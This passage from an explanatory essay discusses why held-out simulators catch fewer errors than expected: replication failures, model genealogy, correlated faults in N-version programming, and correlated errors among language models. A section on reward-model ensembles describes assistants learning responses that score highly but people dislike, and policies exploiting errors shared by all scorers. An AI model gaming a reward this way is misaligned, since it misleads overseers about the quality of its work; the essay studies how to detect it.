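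The cause was a rule for ties. The article described how the program compares each individual with a random other and gives an offspring to the one with the higher score, but it did not specify what happens when the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales had picked the winner at random. When they let the first individual win every tie, donation fell to 4.4%, which matches the original. A planner who wanted the fewest meetings per generation needed to reach a donation rate of 40% would choose three using the original program, but two using the rebuilt ones. The two rebuilds agreed because they handled ties in the same way, so their agreement was no evidence that they handled ties correctly.

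They then changed the model so that people donate only when the difference in tags is strictly smaller than their tolerance. Donation stopped completely in every setting they tried, so nearly all donations had gone to individuals with exactly the same tag. When Edmonds and Hales added a little noise to the copying of tags between generations, donation with three chances fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. The original article had presented the model as showing cooperation among people who are sufficiently similar, but Edmonds and Hales conclude that it only shows cooperation among exact copies. The rebuild led them to this weakness in the theory, but they found it by changing an assumption, and a faithful copy would not have revealed it.

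A later case took longer to resolve. In 2002, Macy and Sato published a simulation to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. In it, moderate mobility between neighbourhoods taught people to judge strangers, but very high mobility made trust collapse. They presented this as a warning to the United States. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, programmed the model from its description and could not reproduce the main effects. They had to interpret several unclear passages, including one in which people in the model "give the appropriate signal" of their intentions. For cheats, this could mean either an honest signal or one that helped them cheat.

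Macy and Sato then released their code. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, found that it made newcomers to a neighbourhood wait a full round before adjusting their willingness to trade with strangers, an assumption the article never mentioned. When Will removed the delay, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers. Macy and Sato agreed to use Will's version, but they also halved the rate at which people learn. Trust then nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2 and declined after that. In the original results, the decline began at 0.9, far above the mobility of any rich country.

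A government using this theory to choose a housing policy would have received three different answers: to encourage high mobility, to leave mobility alone, or to aim for a mobility of about 0.2. Macy and Sato regard the last result as stronger support for their theory than the original. That seems too generous, because they chose the new learning rate after the effect had vanished at the old one. The case also shows the limits of rebuilding a simulator, since all of these programs assume that people learn to trust in the way Macy and Sato suppose.

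### Separate teams with separate theories

The strongest held-out simulator comes from people who did not work on the training simulator and who disagree with its builders about how the world works. The 1998 interest-rate rules transferred well among models built by different groups of economists. Tetlow thinks they looked so robust because all of those models assumed accurate foresight, and a wide range of badly chosen coefficients does little harm in such models. His own versions of FRB/US came from one institution but assumed less foresight, and exchanging coefficients between them raised the Taylor rule's loss by 66% and 80%.

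Counting teams would therefore have been a misleading way to judge which test was harder. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules and loss functions, but it is consistent with the later failures in the backward-looking model. To detect an error about expectations, one model with a different theory of expectations is more useful than several new programs with the same theory.

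### How to check ancestry

Builders don't always know what their simulator has inherited from earlier ones, and users know less. Climate scientists have studied this inheritance most thoroughly. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the family tree of 167 climate models, 114 of which were in the international comparisons that climate assessments draw on. They searched the literature, the information that modelling centres submit with their results, and the centres' websites, and concentrated on the code for the atmosphere because the treatment of clouds causes most of the disagreement about how much the planet will warm.

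Climate modelling centres often copy an existing model and develop it under a new name, so outsiders may mistake it for a new model. New Zealand's climate model, for instance, shares its development with the British one. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023) sorts climate models into 12 main families and reports that relatives often have similar climate properties. Choosing one model per institute is therefore a poor way to get independent models, because it can keep close relatives from different institutes and discard one of two quite different models from the same institute.

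Results alone are not a reliable guide to models' ancestry, since two models may agree because they share code or because both are right. Kuma and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers assembled river basin models from interchangeable parts, so they knew the true family tree. The researchers then tried to recover the tree from the models' output, but could not do so completely.

A team that tests policies can adapt the climate scientists' method. It can read each simulator's list of imported libraries and version history, look up which earlier models and datasets the documentation cites, and compare who wrote them. It should also ask the builders, because few simulators have complete public records. The two groups of builders should record their conversations with each other, because each clarification passes one group's interpretation to the other. Axtell and colleagues,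 for example, needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities in Axelrod's text. Programmers who work separately sometimes make the same mistakes, so two simulators can share errors even if these checks find no connection between them.

### Identical and fraternal twins

Weather forecasters have names for degrees of relatedness between simulators. They estimate how much a new satellite's measurements would improve forecasts before anybody pays for it. They use one simulator in place of the real atmosphere, calculate what the satellite would measure there, add some measurement error and feed the results to a forecasting model. Then they compare the forecasts with what happened in the simulated atmosphere.

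In an identical-twin experiment, the same program produces both the simulated atmosphere and the forecasts, so the forecasting model has exactly the right physics and only the starting conditions are uncertain. These forecasts tend to be too accurate, which makes them a poor guide to how well the system would handle the real atmosphere. In a fraternal-twin experiment, the two programs are related but different. They may be two versions of one model, or the same model with a different resolution or treatment of clouds. The forecasts then contain some physics errors, but the experiment can't reveal errors that both programs inherited. For a stricter test, forecasters use an atmosphere simulated by a separately developed model.

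Rerunning a policy in its training simulator with new random seeds is equivalent to an identical-twin experiment, and exchanging rules between versions of FRB/US is a fraternal-twin experiment. A good score in either is a minimum requirement, but a bad score is more informative because it means the policy failed in a simulator made to resemble the one it was trained in.

Forecasters also check the simulated experiment against real forecasting. They leave out an existing instrument's data from both and see whether the forecasts get worse by about the same amount. If they don't, using an unrelated simulator doesn't help, because the simulated experiment gives the wrong value for data that forecasters already understand.

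### Why difference is not enough

An absurd simulator could differ from the training simulator in every layer, but good policies would fail in it, and those failures would not be evidence against them. Tetlow makes this complaint about much of the research on monetary rules, which in his view relies on "toy" models that fit the data too poorly to guide policy. The FRB/US versions are attractive partly because the Fed's staff used each of them to advise decision-makers.

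The disputed tax rate from an earlier section shows the danger. A top rate of 53% raised more revenue than the existing 40% in simulator A, where the elasticity e was 0.1, and in simulator B, where it was 0.6. A third team then contributes simulator C, where e is 3. There the 40% rate raises 4.0 coins and the 53% rate only 1.8, so the policy that did better in A and B fails in C.

The government can check C against the last tax change. Suppose that the top rate once rose from 35% to 40%. The formula used earlier implies that taxable income in the bracket changed by a factor of

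$$\left(\frac{1-0.40}{1-0.35}\right)^{1.5\,e}$$

That is a fall of about 1% in A, 7% in B and 30% in C. If tax records show a fall of 4%, plus or minus 4 percentage points, A and B are credible models of this population and C is not. The elasticities in A and B still differ by a factor of six, so testing a policy optimized in one on the other remains demanding.

This check uses the response to a change in policy. If the government had only compared each simulator with current revenue, the builders of C could have passed by assuming there were more rich people to begin with. Even so, passing the check is only weak evidence that a simulator is accurate at a rate as high as 87%.

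A team can also put too much weight on credibility. If it ranks simulators by their fit to past data and keeps the best, it may end up with several that were tuned to the same records, and lose the difference it wanted. Kuma and colleagues point out that ranking climate models by performance can favour those whose errors happen to cancel out, and can discard unusual but plausible ones. Giving extra weight to unusual models has the opposite problem of favouring outliers. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum standard of credibility in advance and apply it to the training simulator as well. Among the simulators that meet the standard, the team then chooses the one that differs most from the training simulator in the layer where it suspects an error, rather than the one with the best fit.

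### A short checklist

1. List the errors in the training simulator that would do the most harm, and note the layer each belongs to: code, authors' blind spots, data, theory, numerical method or welfare measure.
2. Trace the ancestry of both simulators, including libraries, datasets, language models and people. Don't rely on their names or on differences in their results.
3. For each error on the list, check that the second simulator has a different source for that layer. If it doesn't, find another simulator for that error, even if it is less independent in other respects.
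4. Before scoring the new policy, set a pass mark for credibility. The second simulator should roughly reproduce results under the existing policy and the response to at least one past change, and it should not reject a policy that is known to have worked.
5. Align the two simulators once to look for coding errors, then restore the second simulator's own assumptions for the real test. Do this with the baseline policy, so that nobody adjusts the second simulator in response to the new policy's score.
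6. Publish the list of shared layers next to the score, so that readers can see which errors the test had no chance of finding.

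## When separately built simulators share the same error

Two teams can share no code, data or staff and still make the same mistake. If this happens more often than chance would predict, their errors are correlated. A policy that exploits a shared error passes the held-out test for the same reason it scored well in training.

Such errors have several ordinary causes. Mistakes are more common in the harder parts of a problem. In a tax simulator, adding up revenue is easy, but deciding how quickly people notice and react to a new rate is hard. Builders with the same training often handle a difficulty the same way, as economists did when they assumed accurate foresight in all four models of the 1998 interest-rate study. They may also fit their simulators to the same records, which leaves the same gaps in each. And they leave out the same things because their field has no standard way to model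 them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming of ordinary software, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and failures are independent, a given pair fails together only once in a million.

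In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to process radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

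Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, and in two of those, eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

In the published counts, when one program failed on an input, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. That is 36 times the roughly 0.05% expected under independence, but it still leaves a 98% chance that the second program was right. A majority vote among three programs failed in 0.004% of tests on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that people often cite the experiment as a reason not to use several versions and overlook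 this improvement. They add that some groups of three were much less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular group.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Similar backgrounds don't explain such overlaps, because each common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. However, the students largely agreed about which parts of the task were hardest.

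About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests catch mistakes unique to one programmer but miss common misconceptions. The same could happen with simulators if two teams check their work against the same historical data. They would remove many of their individual errors but keep the ones the data can't expose. The simulators would then contain fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those may be shared.

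### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, in particular Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected that the programming had been casual, the acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

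In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder test cases. They also noted that the six-version experiment's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ. Above all, they could find no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA project that did test for independence, using 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the project reached the same conclusion they had, and one of their critics was on the team.

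Knight and Leveson have better evidence than their critics on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce the number of shared faults, but they had no experiment comparing the two processes on the same task.

The critics counted identical faults, but Knight and Leveson had found that different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. This can happen with simulators too. In the invented tax example, the first simulator has workers choose their hours once and keep them for ten years. Suppose a second team lets workers choose every year, but has them respond to the previous year's rate. The mistakes are different, but a tax of 50% for nine years and 90% in year ten raises 270 coins in both simulators, because hours in year ten still reflect the 50% rate. With either mistake corrected, the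 policy raises 234 coins, which is less than the 250 from a flat tax. The policy would therefore pass a test on the second simulator, even though a line-by-line comparison of the two programs would find no error in common.

### Why separate work does not make errors independent

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained mathematically why such results were likely. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two programmers who work without contact are like two random draws from that population, so the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs X that occur in use gives

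$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(X)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The squared mean would be the probability of both programs failing if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless all the inputs that occur are equally difficult, so even if the programmers work independently, their programs' failures are correlated. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

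Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A random program fails 0.58% of the time. Under independence, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the formula gives 0.37%, which is about 110 times as often. Dividing the formula by the mean failure rate gives the chance that a second program fails on an input where the first has failed:

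$$P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first fails})=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))}{\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]}$$

In the example this is 64%.

The conditional probability is the relevant one for a held-out test. Let x be a policy instead of an input, and let θ(x) be the proportion of simulators that would wrongly score it above the baseline. The search selects policies that score well in the training simulator, including some that the simulator is wrong about. If many other teams would have made the same mistake, a held-out simulator will often be wrong about the same policy. The 64% figure would not carry over exactly, because the search selects for the errors that raise the score most rather than the most common ones.

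The result changes if the second team uses a different method, with its own pattern of difficulty. Call the two patterns θ_A and θ_B. Then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance can be close to zero, or negative if the tasks that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is the mathematical reason to prefer a second simulator based on a different theory. But a team can't use the formula to work out how safe its own pair of simulators is. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating difficulty for a new task is usually impossible, because it would take many independently written programs.

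### The effective number of simulators

The correlation between errors is easier to estimate than difficulty, provided that the true answers are available for some cases. Suppose n simulators predict the revenue from a new tax. Each prediction has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two simulators have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

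$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

With m independent simulators, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of simulators:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five simulators with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Twenty count as 1.9, and no number of them counts as more than 2, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of language models that grade answers, and notes that the denominator is the "standard design effect" of survey statistics. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula compares the variances of raw average errors only if all the panel members' errors have the same variance.

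A held-out test can expose an error as long as one simulator doesn't share it, so the chance that all the simulators share the error matters more than the effective number. The effective number measures how precise an average is, and a held-out test doesn't average anything.

### The chance that an error escapes every test

Suppose a policy exploits an error in its training simulator, and each of three held-out simulators has a 20% chance of sharing that error. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three share the error, and so fail to reveal it, is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

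Now suppose that part of the 20% comes from a common cause, such as a gap in the data that everyone used. With probability 10%, this cause puts the error into all the simulators at once. Otherwise, each simulator has the error independently with probability q. The total for each must still be 20%, so 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, and q is 1/9. The chance of escaping all three tests is then

$$0.1+0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3\approx 0.101$$

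This is about 13 times the figure for independence, although each simulator on its own is exactly as reliable as before.

| Held-out simulators | Error escapes all, independent | Error escapes all, with common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The second simulator helps considerably, the third helps only slightly, and the next seven add almost nothing. Here, the effective number of simulators underestimates the chance that the first three are all wrong. The correlation between any two simulators is 0.44, so the three count as about 1.6, and 0.2 to the power of 1.6 is about 8%. The true figure is 10%, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three are wrong together.

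It would be better to look for a simulator that the common cause can't affect, such as one whose builders collected their own data. If it also has a 20% chance of sharing the error, for unrelated reasons, then it and one of the original three will both miss the error only 4% of the time. Those two are a stronger test than ten simulators with the common cause. Even if the new simulator had a 40% chance of sharing the error, the pair would miss it only 8% of the time.

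The 10% for the common cause is invented, and a real team would struggle to estimate it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Simulator builders have a similar problem, since they would need many policies with known results outside simulation. Until they have those, they should repeat the calculation with several plausible values in place of the 10%.

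### Climate and pandemic models

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined how well 24 models reproduce broad features of the twentieth-century climate, and estimated how much unique information the set contains. Two different methods both gave an effective number much smaller than 24, and each added model contributed less than the one before. Common ancestry is part of the reason, but Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across all the models. Pennell's earlier thesis, *On the effective number of climate models* (2009), points out that the models are of comparable complexity and that modellers build them in similar ways.

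In *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022), Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan compared the models that supplied forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of these models did not project how people would react to the pandemic, and those that did tended to make better long-term forecasts. People become more careful when deaths rise, even without a government order, and relax when deaths fall. Without this feedback, a model tends to predict that an outbreak will keep growing until the government intervenes or too few people are left to infect.

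An omission like this can mislead a policy test. Suppose an outbreak would kill 1,000 people if nobody changed their behaviour, 400 if people took care on their own, and 200 under a strict lockdown. A simulator without voluntary caution would estimate that the lockdown saves 800 lives, but the correct figure is 200. A second simulator with the same omission would appear to confirm the estimate. Both may also fit the first weeks of data well, because few people have changed their behaviour by then. If the government considers the lockdown justified only when it saves at least 500 lives, both simulators would lead it to the wrong decision.

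### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using language models from different companies as simulated people may not make the simulators independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mainly measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This measure does not count models as similar merely because both are usually right. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of such questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of their origin. Replacing both models with better ones could therefore reduce the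 number of errors while making the remaining ones more similar.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

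Kohli also sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that this explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who trace shared errors to difficulty, because they define difficulty as the proportion of programs that fail, and here the programs are language models. Questions on which people agree can still be hard for most language models, and a human reviewer might not think to check them.

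The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

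Even strongly correlated models can help detect errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A team that investigated every disagreement would therefore notice most of the errors it would miss by following the majority. Some disagreements are false alarms, however, and investigating disagreements takes evidence from outside the models.

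None of these studies involved simulated people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulated users, all language models, with real people who had asked an AI assistant for help with coding or writing. For each task, they took 5,000 real conversations and had every simulated user pursue the same goals. A language model then described how each user made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently two groups of users were spread across them, with 0 meaning identical.

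Two sets of real users differed by only 0.03 on the coding task, while the best simulated user differed from real users by 0.25 on that task and by 0.41 on the writing task. Mehri and colleagues report that most of the simulated users behaved alike. In 30% of the comparisons between simulated users, the difference was below 0.10, and the most typical ones differed from the others by about 0.15 on average. The differences between simulated users come from a separate clustering, so they are not exactly comparable with the distances to real users, but they suggest that many simulated users are closer to one another than to people.

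A policy trained with one strong model as its simulated user might never encounter some common user behaviour. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced the terse, commanding messages that real users send, and was too enthusiastic and polite. Mixing simulated users helped only if they behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together came closer to real users than either did alone, but combining gemma-4-31B-it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse result than gemma-4-31B-it alone. This favours testing on a held-out simulated user that behaves differently from the others. The clearest example is UserLM-8b, which its developers trained to write like a user. It is less certain how closely it matches real people, because its training data overlap with the conversations that Mehri and colleagues used for the comparison. They also did not train any policies,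 so nobody knows how many of the shared peculiarities a policy could exploit.

These correlations also matter when language models write the simulators. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification because code is now easy to generate. A team could now generate ten held-out simulators in an afternoon. If similar models write all ten, the table's common-cause column is probably a better guide than its independence column.

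### Ensembles of reward models

Machine-learning researchers have tried to stop exploitation by combining several imperfect scorers. To train an assistant, developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a response. The assistant may then learn to give responses that get high scores from the reward model but that people don't like. An ensemble of several reward models should help if their errors differ, since a response has to score well on all or most of them.

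In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model ensembles. In one, the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. In the other, the members were also pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better than shared pretraining, as one would expect if a common starting point causes common errors.

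Neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploitation. In a task that called for helpful answers, for instance, the assistant drifted towards writing lists because all the members of the ensemble overvalued them. As in the common-cause example, this error had a shared source. The members had learned from the same human preference data, so separate pretraining could not remove a misleading pattern in those data. The ensemble filtered out the errors peculiar to one member, but the policy could still be optimized to exploit the errors that all of them shared.

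Later results suggest that using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, and the nine models were again equivalent to only about two independent judges. Because that experiment measured errors on fixed examples, its average may understate the damage a policy could do by searching for responses that all nine judges get wrong.

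### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins defended the use of several unrealistic models. He reasoned that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In one example, he used several models to derive the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live under a broad range of conditions.

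Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this reasoning rarely works. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must also be true. But Levins was discussing models that are all false, and it isn't clear why agreement between false models should count as evidence. The result may come from an assumption that all the models share, and Levins had not explained what makes models independent. For example, pandemic models that leave out voluntary caution could agree about the benefit of a lockdown because they share that omission.

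Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova extended the criticism in *Buyer beware* (2011). Modellers can vary some of their assumptions, but they always keep others, including idealizations that nobody believes. Agreement between models therefore shows at most that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that changed. They conclude that comparing models is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) raise a related concern in climate research, arguing that what agreement between models means depends on how independent the models are.

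Jonah Schupbach replied in 2018, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, that models don't have to be independent in every respect. A new model adds evidence if it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in water. Pollen grains might have jittered because they were alive. Stone particles jittered too, and although the water and the microscope were the same, this ruled that explanation out.

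His criterion works well for simulators. If a policy keeps its high score in a simulator that a second team wrote from the same description, a programming error is unlikely to explain the score. A third simulator based on that description would add very little evidence, so the next one should be based on a different description.

But builders can use this criterion to rule out only the explanations they think of, and often none of them has considered the omission their simulators share. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova are therefore right that agreement leaves some assumptions untested, but agreement can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the simulators would be to agree if the policy were bad. Suppose a sound policy always passes. In the detection example, passing all three tests multiplies the odds that the policy is sound by 1/0.008, or 125, if the simulators are independent.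 With the common cause, it multiplies them by about 10, and adding more simulators with the same common cause could never raise that factor above 10.

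## What carries over from held-out test sets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, the held-out test set. The mathematics that justifies this method only partly justifies running a frozen policy in a held-out simulator, although the two procedures look similar.

### The sampling argument

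A test set gives a trustworthy estimate if its examples are independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use, and if nobody used those examples to choose the model. Suppose φ(x) is the model's score on example x, between 0 and 1, and the test set has n examples. A standard inequality limits the chance that the average test score misses the true average by τ or more:

$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x)]\right|\ge\tau\right)\le 2e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

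Changing one of n test examples moves the average score by at most 1/n, and the effects of independent examples mostly cancel out. With 10,000 examples, the average is within 0.014 of its true value with 95% probability, however complicated the model is.

A frozen policy is independent of the held-out simulator if nobody used that simulator to choose it. But the simulator's runs are draws from its own simulated world, not from reality. If $\hat J_B(\pi)$ is the policy's average score over n runs in simulator B, then

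$$\hat J_B(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\left[\hat J_B(\pi)-J_B(\pi)\right]+\left[J_B(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right]$$

The first bracket is sampling noise, which the inequality shows will shrink with more runs. The second is the simulator's error, which does not depend on the number of runs. If B overstates the policy's score by 0.1, the average over a million runs will still be about 0.1 too high.

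Only adding simulators can reduce the second bracketed term. Suppose, generously, that simulators' errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that single runs within a simulator vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With k simulators and n runs in each, the standard error of the average score is $\sqrt{100/k+400/(kn)}$.

| Simulators | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
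|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 |

Fifty runs spread over five simulators are more informative than 20,000 runs in two.

Teams often have only two to five simulators, a very small sample. Suppose a policy would fail in a share $p$ of all the simulators that competent builders might write. If a team could draw $k$ of these at random, the policy would pass in all $k$ with probability $(1-p)^k$. At 95% confidence, three passes out of three are compatible with failure in up to 63% of all such simulators, and five out of five with failure in up to 45%. To bring that limit below 5%, the policy would have to pass in 59 out of 59.

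Even these figures are optimistic, because nobody draws simulators at random and shared errors make the effective sample size smaller than the number of simulators. A single simulator that differs in a suspect assumption can still be strong evidence about an error in that assumption. This evidence comes from knowing how the simulators differ, not from the sampling argument.

Singh, who audited the learned simulators for a walking robot, made a similar counting mistake with recordings and later corrected it. An early analysis used 3,200 test trajectories, but they overlapped so much that they amounted to only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the 3,200 accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of the recording.

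### Held-out recordings

A team that fits a simulator to data can hold out some of the data and check the simulator's predictions against it. This is a useful test of the simulator, but it does not replace testing the policy in a second simulator.

Singh trained networks on a recording of ten 20-second episodes of a robot trotting on flat ground, keeping whole episodes out of training. On those held-out episodes, networks of the main design predicted the joint angles two seconds ahead with an average error of 3.4 degrees. But when policies trained in three such networks controlled the robot in the separate physics model, it fell in all 80 test episodes.

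The held-out episodes were a fair sample of competent trotting, but the policies didn't stay within that range. In simulation, the failed policies reached states and gave commands that lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' own policy. The policy trained in the developers' published network did walk, and its figure was 1.9. When Singh gave the networks the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

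Researchers can test any image classifier on images from the same distribution, because its answers don't affect which images come next. But a policy's actions determine which situations follow, so each new policy creates its own distribution, and recordings made under an old policy don't come from the new policy's distribution.

More data didn't solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million time steps in the physics model and trained new networks on them. After longer training, one of them predicted held-out physics data more accurately than the published network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none inside the published network. Singh attributes part of this failure to input-scaling mistakes in the new networks and to too little training.

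Running a policy already known to work may be a better check of a simulator than measuring its prediction error. Singh ranked the published network and 18 adjusted copies by how well the developers' policy followed its speed commands inside each. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well policies newly trained in each network walked in the physics model. The policies trained in the three copies with the lowest one-step prediction error all failed. However, all the copies came from the published network, so the check may only measure how far each had moved from it.

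### A simulated partner from the other half of the data

Another approach is to hold out data and use them to build a second simulated person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they collected 12 to 17 usable recordings of two people playing together. They split these at random into two groups and fitted a model of a human player to each group. They trained the policy with the first model as its partner and tested it with the second.

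Policies trained only with AI partners like themselves scored very well with such partners but much worse with the test partner. The policy trained with the first human model did much better with the test partner, but it still fell short of what Carroll and colleagues call the gold standard, a policy trained with the test partner itself. This shortfall is the policy's regret, the amount it lost because its training partner differed from the test partner.

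They also tried a program that plans its moves by predicting its partner's. Given the exact model of its partner, it did well in the two kitchens where planning was feasible. When it planned for the first human model but played with the second, it got stuck in loops. It had relied on details of the first model that the second didn't share, so testing with even a closely related partner revealed a serious weakness.

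But both human models were neural networks with the same 64 inputs, fitted by the same method, and both made a random move after standing still for three time steps. Neither could learn during a game. In two of the kitchens, they played much worse than people. The test could therefore show that a policy depended on chance features of one half of the recordings, but not that it depended on an error the method introduced into both models. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the first model was probably closer to the second than to a real person.

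Carroll and colleagues then tested three kinds of policy with 60 people, each playing with only one kind. The policy trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the two trained without human data, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. They suggest that people learned to work around their partner's habits, which mainly helped the less flexible policies. If so, leaving this learning out of both human models exaggerated the policy's advantage but did not change which policy scored best.

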